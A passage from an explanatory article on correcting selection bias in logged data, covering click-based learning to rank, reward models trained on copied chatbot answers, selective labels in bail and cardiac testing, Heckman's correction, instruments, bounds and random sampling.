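Weighting lowered the score in three of the four comparisons, and by a lot in the language models. Other corrections helped in some comparisons and hurt in others. Whether the model learned from single pages or whole lists made a larger and more consistent difference. For comparison, a random order scores 6.69, and BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, scores 9.54. BM25 beat every model the researchers trained on clicks, including those that used the BM25 score as an input.

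The corrections did improve click prediction for every kind of input the researchers tried. For the small model in the first row, propensity weighting reduced the log loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.221 to 0.214. This shows that position bias is real and that the methods captured some of it. But a model that knows a result's position can predict clicks better without learning any more about which pages are good.

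### Why better click prediction didn't improve the ranking

The correction assumes that people click a result whenever they notice it and find it relevant, and that noticing depends only on position. If people's behaviour is more complicated, the weights will be wrong. Hager and colleagues considered this but doubted that it was the whole explanation, because position weights had still helped in earlier simulations of more complex behaviour.

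Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found some support for propensity weighting. In Baidu sessions with at least one click, about two-thirds of users clicked once, a third clicked twice and 1.2% clicked more often. Someone who has found a good page may ignore an equally good one below it, and training then treats the second page as worse. They added a weight for the chance that a whole list gets any click. On a scale where a perfect order scores 1, the ranking scored 0.4948 with no correction, 0.4925 with position weights alone and 0.5020 with both kinds of weight. The improvement over no correction was statistically significant but only about 1.5%, and was greatest for rare searches.

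Another possible cause is the logging ranker, the Baidu system that ordered the results in the log. It tends to put good pages at the top, so a model may attribute clicks to a page's position when they were due to its quality. De Haan and Hager (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*. They trained a model to reproduce Baidu's order and found that this order was better than random, so confounding was possible. But two published remedies lowered the ranking score from 0.375 to 0.369 and 0.366, and 0.366 is also the score with no correction. The model also did no worse on searches that Baidu's ranker handled well.

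Yu, Bi and colleagues did get small gains from these remedies, the largest being from 0.4948 to 0.4983. The two studies used different inputs and learning methods, and De Haan and Hager point out that one of the remedies was designed for a method other than theirs.

*Unidentified and Confounded?*, by Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), explains when a logging ranker can do harm. In the model they study, the log-odds of a click are the sum of a position effect and the page's relevance. Suppose one page appears only in first place, where half of users click it, and another only in second place, where 27% do. The log-odds are 0 and −1, either because the second page is less relevant or because second place lowers the log-odds of a click. This is the same problem as separating a driver's preference for a route from the log's tendency to keep trips on it.

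A page that appears in both positions makes it possible to separate the two effects, and so do different pages with similar features. The logging ranker then adds no bias if the click model is right. If the model is wrong and its errors are related to where the ranker places pages, the ranker can make the bias worse. So a wrong click model and confounding by the ranker may be parts of the same problem. In simulations, the researchers reduced the harm with extra weights that adjust for how unevenly the ranker distributes pages across positions.

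Users and experts may also want different things. Experts judge a page against the words of a search, but a user may be partway through a longer task and looking for something specific. De Haan and Hager found that a model trained on expert ratings had a DCG of 10.95, while their best click-trained model had 7.62. The inputs therefore contained enough information to predict what experts like, but the click-trained models didn't learn to use it. This doesn't show that the experts' ranking would please users more, because the test also used expert ratings.

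Hager and colleagues note further differences between the log and the test. Users saw only the top ten results, while experts also rated pages from much further down. Only 12.7% of the searches that experts rated appear in the training log. Separating a failed correction from a disagreement between users and experts would require both clicks and expert ratings for the same searches, and this dataset has very few such searches.

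### Learning a reward model from copied answers

Chatbot logs contain similar signals. A user who copies an answer into a document probably found it useful, and copying takes less effort than rating. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on such behaviour.

They note that an uncopied answer isn't necessarily bad, so treating it as bad creates false negatives. They also note that people are more likely to copy some kinds of answer than others. For example, people may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy part of a friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

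ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities for each answer, the chance *p* that the user likes it and the chance *t* that the user is in a position to act on that opinion. A copy requires both, so its probability is *p* × *t*. If nobody copied the answer, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

With *p* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.5, an uncopied answer has a 43% chance of being good. With *t* at 0.1, the chance is 57%, because the lack of a copy is then only weak evidence against the answer. In the first case, training treats the uncopied answer as 43% good and 57% bad, uses these fractions to improve the estimates of *p* and *t*, then recalculates the fractions and repeats. Copied answers count as entirely good.

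Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the fractions are right. The fractions are hard to get right because the log records only how often people copy each kind of answer. A copy rate of 30% fits both a *p* of 0.6 with a *t* of 0.5 and a *p* of 0.3 with a *t* of 1. As with the thumbs, choosing between them requires outside information or has to rely on the structure of the model. The method also assumes that liking an answer and acting on it are independent for a given answer, and that nobody copies an answer they dislike.

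The ImplicitRM paper reports tests on three public datasets. HelpSteer contains ratings of how helpful answers are, UltraFeedback contains overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains labels for how harmful answers are. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model's predictions explain.

| Dataset | No correction | Propensity weighting | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
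|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Ordinary propensity weighting helped little, and it made results worse on HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of such methods to false negatives, because these methods still treat every uncopied answer as bad. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although some other methods had smaller absolute errors on the first two.

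They then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small language models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave safe responses 92.6% of the time on the HarmBench test when trained with ImplicitRM, and 83.8% of the time when trained with the uncorrected reward model. The test counts a refusal as safe, so it doesn't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

None of this comes from a real log of copying. The researchers simulated the selection: they divided the ratings into good and bad, then hid the labels of all the bad answers and some of the good ones. According to their appendix, the simulated chance of copying depended on how good the answer was, and they then hid or revealed good answers at random to reach a chosen proportion. Good factual answers and good conversations would therefore have had much the same chance of counting as copied. This is a reasonable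 test of how the method handles false negatives, but it barely tests the selection problem the method was designed to solve.

Wang and colleagues report that R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646 when they fixed *t* instead of letting the model learn it, and they conclude that the chance of acting varies between answers. But R² would also fall if that chance were the same for every answer and *t* were fixed at the wrong value.

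## What can be done when the reason for selection is not in the log?

A judge who decides on bail has to predict whether the defendant, if released, will miss the court date or commit another crime. Only if the judge releases the defendant can anyone find out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls such data *selectively labelled*, because people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Lending and hiring have the same problem. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

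The judge also sees things that the case file omits, such as how the defendant behaves in court. If these are related to risk, weighting by recorded features leaves a bias. This matters in the United States, where over 60% of people live in places that use risk-assessment tools for such decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

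### Contraction

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. In this invented example, "failed" means missing court or committing another crime.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 600 | 800 |
| Released and failed | 120 | 170 |

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called *contraction* for comparing an algorithm with the strict judge. The algorithm ranks the 800 people whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, by predicted risk and jails the riskiest 200. If 80 of those 200 had failed, 90 failures remain among the other 600. The strict judge also released 600 people from a similar caseload, and 120 of them failed, so the algorithm would have prevented a quarter of those failures without jailing more people.

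Nobody has to guess an outcome, because everyone the algorithm releases was released by the lenient judge. But the 200 people whom the judge jailed stay in jail, so the algorithm benefits from anything the judge noticed about them. Contraction also can't evaluate a policy that releases more than 80% of defendants, and it is imprecise if the lenient judge handled few cases.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions on a large scale. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Contraction alone cannot produce the first figure, because an algorithm that jails the same number of people but chooses different ones must release some whom the judges jailed. The study therefore had to estimate how those people would have behaved.

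Judges don't necessarily use their extra information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. Judges' decisions add bias to the data when they react to extra information that predicts behaviour, but not when they react only to things unrelated to risk.

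### When selection reverses a prediction

Doctors also choose whom to test, partly on symptoms missing from a model's data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from patients who later had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted fairly well which of these patients would need a stent or bypass, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients whom doctors hadn't tested, the AUCs for death or another major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478. These are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the models tended to give higher scores to the patients who did better.

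One explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 an abnormal one. In each group, 100 have a hidden disease that causes symptoms but doesn't affect the ECG. A visible disease affects another 50 patients with normal ECGs and 200 with abnormal ones. Doctors test 80% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among patients with normal ECGs, they test 90% of those with the hidden disease, because of their symptoms, and 10% of the rest.

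| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, all patients | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Ill, tested patients | 95 of 180 (53%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Ill, untested patients | 55 of 820 (7%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients will learn that a normal ECG is a bad sign. Weighting by the ECG doesn't help, because every tested patient with a normal ECG gets the same weight, so the 53% doesn't change. Weights that also account for symptoms would restore the 15%. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, too, weights based on the ECG alone didn't prevent the reversal, but weights based on the true selection probabilities did.

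They also used a Chinese hospital's records to train separate models for different diagnoses, then applied them to the untested patients. The models for three kinds of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. The share of patients with a major cardiac event fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth of the angina model's scores to 5.7% in the highest. A model trained on all the diagnoses together performed close to chance.

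A developer who can't record the symptoms might therefore do better by predicting only what the ECG can show. The evidence for the mechanism is good but indirect. The tested and untested patients had different outcome measures, and a cardiac event can happen for reasons other than a missed diagnosis, so part of the drop may come from this difference in measures.

### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman worked on a similar problem with wages, which are known only for people who have jobs. People are more likely to take a job when the offer is unusually good, so the wages of workers overstate what others could earn. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) adapts his two-stage correction to search results.

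The first stage predicts each person's chance of having a job from recorded facts, using workers and non-workers alike. It then calculates a correction term, the *inverse Mills ratio*:

λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the predicted chance of selection, the area under a bell curve up to *z*, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*. The ratio φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*) measures how strong the unrecorded reasons for working must have been, on average, among the people who do work. It is 0.20 for people with a 90% chance of working, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. It rises as the chance falls because somebody who works despite a low predicted chance probably had a strong unrecorded reason.

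The second stage predicts wages from the recorded facts and λ together. If each unit of λ goes with an extra $2 an hour, workers whose predicted chance of having a job was 10% earn on average $3.50 an hour more than similar people would, and those whose chance was 90% earn $0.40 more. Subtracting these amounts gives the average wage that all similar people could expect, including those without jobs.

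The method needs the recorded facts about people who weren't selected, and it assumes that the unrecorded influences on selection and outcome follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. It works best with a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, such as the local cost of childcare in a study of wages. Without one, λ depends on the same facts that predict wages, and the analyst can separate its effect from theirs only because λ is a curved function of those facts. If the true curve has another shape, the correction may be wrong, and the error is hard to detect from the data.

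In a search log, the unselected cases are pages that the engine never showed. Ordinary propensity weighting can't recover them because their chance of being seen is zero. Ovaisi and colleagues included these pages in the first stage, then predicted clicks in the second. They simulated clicks on results that experts had rated for relevance, and varied the number of top results that users saw from 1 to 30.

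Heckman's method ranked relevant pages higher than propensity weighting did when position didn't affect what users noticed, and when users noticed the tenth result a tenth as often as the first. Propensity weighting did better when users noticed the tenth result only 3% as often as the first. Heckman's method also handled clicks on irrelevant pages better.

This test is weaker than it looks. The researchers used no variable that affected selection but not clicks. More importantly, the simulation contained almost no unrecorded reasons for selection, because the ranker that chose which pages to show used only the recorded features. The researchers also ranked pages by a prediction that includes the λ term. Under their formula, that prediction is the expected click rate for pages that users saw, while the expected rate for any page, seen or not, omits the term.

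### Decision-makers as an instrument

Random assignment to judges provides the kind of variable that Heckman's method wants. Statisticians call it an *instrument*, something that changes whether an outcome gets recorded but has no other connection with the outcome. (The shadow variables used for interrupted episodes work the other way round, since they are related to the outcome but have no separate effect on recording.)

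Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show when an instrument gives the exact answer. Let *D* be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, *Y* be 1 if the defendant then fails, and *Z* be a number that identifies the judge. Among defendants with the same recorded features,

failure rate = Cov(*D* × *Y*, *Z*) / Cov(*D*, *Z*)

With two judges, this is the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases. For the strict and lenient judges, it gives (170 − 120)/(800 − 600) = 25%. The formula uses the lenient judge's extra releases to represent all defendants, including those whom both judges would jail.

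Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right if and only if the judges' difference in leniency is uncorrelated with the defendants' unrecorded risk. Suppose the file doesn't show who has a steady job. Half of the defendants have one, and 10% of them would fail if released, compared with 40% of the others, so the true failure rate is 25%. The table compares the strict judge with two possible lenient ones.

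| | Released, with a job | Released, without a job | All released | Failed | Formula's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 80% | 40% | 600 | 120 | |
| Lenient with everyone | 100% | 60% | 800 | 170 | 25% |
| Lenient only with people without jobs | 80% | 80% | 800 | 200 | 40% |

In the second row, the lenient judge releases 20 percentage points more of both kinds of people, so the extra releases have the same average risk as the whole caseload. In the third row, the extra releases are all high-risk. An analyst who has only the totals can't tell which kind of judge produced them.

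Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for general use. Judges are supposed to look for risk, so the extra defendants a lenient judge releases probably aren't typical. The method also requires that judges affect the outcome only through release. If lenient judges also impose closer supervision, for example, their defendants may behave differently for that reason.

### Treating experts' agreement as an answer

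Some kinds of people never receive the decision that would reveal their outcome, and comparing judges cannot help if every judge makes the same choice about them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

They propose trusting the experts in such cases. The log contains every decision, so a model can first learn to predict the human decision from the recorded features. If the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below a small threshold, such as 5%, the method fills in the outcome the experts seem to expect. It then weights the remaining observed cases in the usual way.

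The researchers tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. The method made no difference to overall accuracy on the real data, probably because the workers were rarely unanimous about dismissing a report. It helped a lot in a partly simulated version, but the researchers had set the outcomes in that version so that the confidently dismissed reports were harmless.

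Agreement among experts is good evidence when they have learned from experience, but poor evidence when they share a prejudice. In that case, filling in their decisions would train the model on the prejudice as if it were fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that the method doesn't correct for unrecorded reasons in cases where experts disagree.

### Bounds

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still report a range. At the help desk, staff used fix B in 500 calls. The log has 260 of them, including 200 successes. B's success rate is therefore between 40% (200/500), if all 240 missing calls failed, and 88% (440/500), if they all succeeded.

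| | Calls made | Calls in the log | Successes in the log | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | 500 | 480 | 300 | 60% | 64% |
| Fix B | 500 | 260 | 200 | 40% | 88% |

Each range is as wide as the share of calls that are missing, 4% for A and 48% for B. Collecting more calls at the same recording rates wouldn't narrow the ranges. Because they overlap, an analyst can't tell from the log which fix is better, although the recorded rates of 62.5% for A and 76.9% for B seemed to favor B. B's true rate is at the bottom of its range, which shows why an analyst shouldn't report the midpoint in place of the range.

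*Sensitivity analysis* asks how far the missing cases would have to differ from the recorded ones to change the conclusion. If all of A's missing calls failed, B is better only if more than 100 (42%) of its 240 missing calls succeeded. If all of A's missing calls succeeded, B needs more than 50%. The manager can ask the engineers whether they fix roughly half or more of the calls that reach them after B has been tried. They may be able to answer that even if they can't give an exact figure.

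Other analyses limit how far the true selection probabilities can be from the estimated ones, then report the worst result within that limit. The limit is an assumption too, and *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) objects that nobody can verify it from the selected data.

Comparing the records of several decision-makers can narrow a range without the strong condition that the exact formula needs. The lenient judge's records put the failure rate between 17% and 37%, and the strict judge's put it between 12% and 52%. With random assignment, both ranges must contain the same true rate, so it lies between the higher of the two minimums and the lower of the two maximums. Here that is the lenient judge's range. But the usually strict judge may release more defendants of some kinds, and combining the records then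 helps. Chen and colleagues use ranges like these to train a classifier that does as well as possible in the worst case.

Logged data can show that another rule is better than the current one even when the failure rate is unknown. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, fill in every missing outcome with the current rule's answer, so that the current rule makes no errors on those cases. If another rule still makes fewer errors, it must be better whatever the missing outcomes are.

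Suppose the current rule predicts failure for all 1,000 defendants of a certain kind. Judges released 700 of them, and 600 didn't fail. Even if all 300 jailed defendants would have failed, the current rule is wrong 600 times and the opposite prediction only 400 times. The opposite prediction therefore makes at least 200 fewer errors. If judges had released only 400, of whom 350 didn't fail, the opposite prediction could be wrong up to 650 times, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

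Liu and colleagues extend this to two groups of people, such as two ethnic groups. They show how to find a single rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less equal in how often it selects people from each, if the data can establish that such a rule exists. The proof allows any reason for selection, but it needs some recorded outcomes of both types for every kind of person, so it doesn't cover people whom nobody releases. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the method to real data, and in a log with many missing outcomes the test may often find no such rule.

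### Counting what gets discarded

The ranges for A and B depend on knowing that staff made 500 calls with each fix. If the log showed only the 260 recorded B calls, B's success rate could be anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, because any number of other calls might be missing. The easiest improvement is therefore to record that an episode took place, even if its content is deleted.

Calculating bounds requires only a daily total for each action, which reveals little about any one person unless the numbers are very small. The first stage of Heckman's correction uses the features of every unselected case. Keeping those features for people who were rejected or asked for deletion is much harder to justify than keeping totals. An organisation can decide which totals it needs before it deletes anything, and then keep only those.

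Liu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to have logging capabilities and appropriate accuracy. They warn that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may be wrong, so a company could document its system carefully and still leave out the cases that matter most.

### Keeping or accepting some rejects

Even a small random sample of the missing episodes can greatly narrow the range of possible values. Suppose the help desk looks up a random 24 of the 240 missing B calls in the engineers' system and finds that all 24 failed. With 95% confidence, at most about 12% of the missing calls succeeded. B's success rate is then between 40% and 46%, a range of about 6 points instead of 48, so A is better. Each missing call also had a known one-in-ten chance of being sampled, so propensity weighting can use the sampled calls without a model of why calls go missing.

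A missing outcome is easy to recover if a discarded record of it still exists elsewhere. If the outcome never happened, the only way to observe it is to make a different decision, such as lending to a few applicants whom the bank would normally refuse. If borrowers repay nothing on 30 of 100 such loans of $1,000, the information costs the bank $30,000, minus the interest from the other 70.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* treats this as a trade-off between short-term losses from learning and better decisions later. In its simplest case, where all applicants look alike, the best policy is to accept them as long as their estimated success rate is above a threshold that rises as outcomes accumulate. Taking more risk at the start makes sense because early outcomes can improve many later decisions.

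In bail decisions, randomly releasing a few of the people judges would jail gives those people their freedom, but one of them could harm someone who never agreed to the experiment. Jailing people at random would be indefensible, and also useless, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Comparing judges who already differ in how often they release people is less informative but puts nobody at additional risk.

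### Asking people at random

Feedback is easier to collect, but people can decline to give it. In the chatbot example, 1,000 conversations produced 30 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, so without further assumptions the share of satisfied users is between 3% and 95%. Asking randomly chosen users doesn't solve this by itself. With the 2% response rate of Google's satisfaction surveys, the range is still 98 points wide.

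It is often better to ask fewer people and try harder to get a reply. If an operator asks 200 random users, sends reminders and gets 160 answers, the range for those 200 is only 20 points wide. Sampling error adds about 7 points either way. Collecting a million more voluntary thumbs ratings wouldn't narrow the range this much.

The operator can also send reminders to a random half of the sample. If a reminder makes people more likely to answer but doesn't change their opinion, it is an instrument and supplies the selection variable that Ovaisi and colleagues lacked. A large payment may be a poor instrument, because it could make people feel more generous towards the product.

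Reminders take up users' time, and people must remain free to ignore them. An operator who makes answering compulsory may get careless answers. Some of the gap will therefore remain, and reporting the number of refusals shows readers how large it is.

### Calibrating a large log with a small sample

Random samples are usually too small to train a system, but they can correct a much larger log. For the chatbot, the thumbs alone couldn't show how many users were satisfied. If a random sample shows that 60% were, the operator can work out how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond and weight the thumbs accordingly, as long as those response rates stay the same. A sample of 400 conversations would measure satisfaction to within about 5 percentage points.

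Li and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on the LaunchCast songs and the online shop's coats. For the songs, they combined 311,704 ratings of songs that users chose themselves with 2,700 ratings of random songs. They gave each rating of a self-chosen song an adjustable weight, in addition to its propensity weight, so that the model's weighted error on these ratings would match its average error on the random ones. They added this step to several existing methods, including AutoDebias, which uses the random ratings to tune its propensities and its predictions of missing ratings.

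The table shows how well each method ordered the top five items for each user, on a scale where a perfect order scores 1. The test used separate random ratings.

| Method | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen ratings only | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Self-chosen and random ratings pooled | 0.554 | 0.503 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.549 | 0.509 |
| AutoDebias | 0.645 | 0.522 |
| AutoDebias with the extra weights | 0.670 | 0.544 |

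Propensity weighting barely changed the order of the songs here, although Schnabel and colleagues had found that it greatly reduced the error in predicted ratings. Pooling the two sets of ratings did little because the self-chosen ratings outnumbered the random ones by more than 100 to 1. Training on the random ratings alone gave the worst results. Using the random ratings to correct the self-chosen ones worked much better, at least for songs.

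The extra weights have to match only an average error, which many different sets of weights could do. A model might therefore predict ratings that are too high for one kind of song and too low for another, while the average looks right. The researchers also used another 2,700 random ratings to choose their settings, so the method needed twice as many as the main figure.

Li and colleagues describe random ratings as costly, slow to collect and bad for users' experience, since people have to listen to songs they would never have picked. Requiring consent can also reintroduce selection. The songs in the LaunchCast test were random, but the listeners were volunteers, whose tastes may differ from those of people who don't volunteer.

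The difficulty is greater with chatbots, where a random sample may include conversations about somebody's health or marriage. If reviewers read only the conversations of users who consent, and 40% consent, the sample can't show how satisfied the other 60% are. Asking users to rate their own conversations avoids showing private text to a stranger, but the ratings measure whether users liked the answer, and they may like an answer that is wrong.
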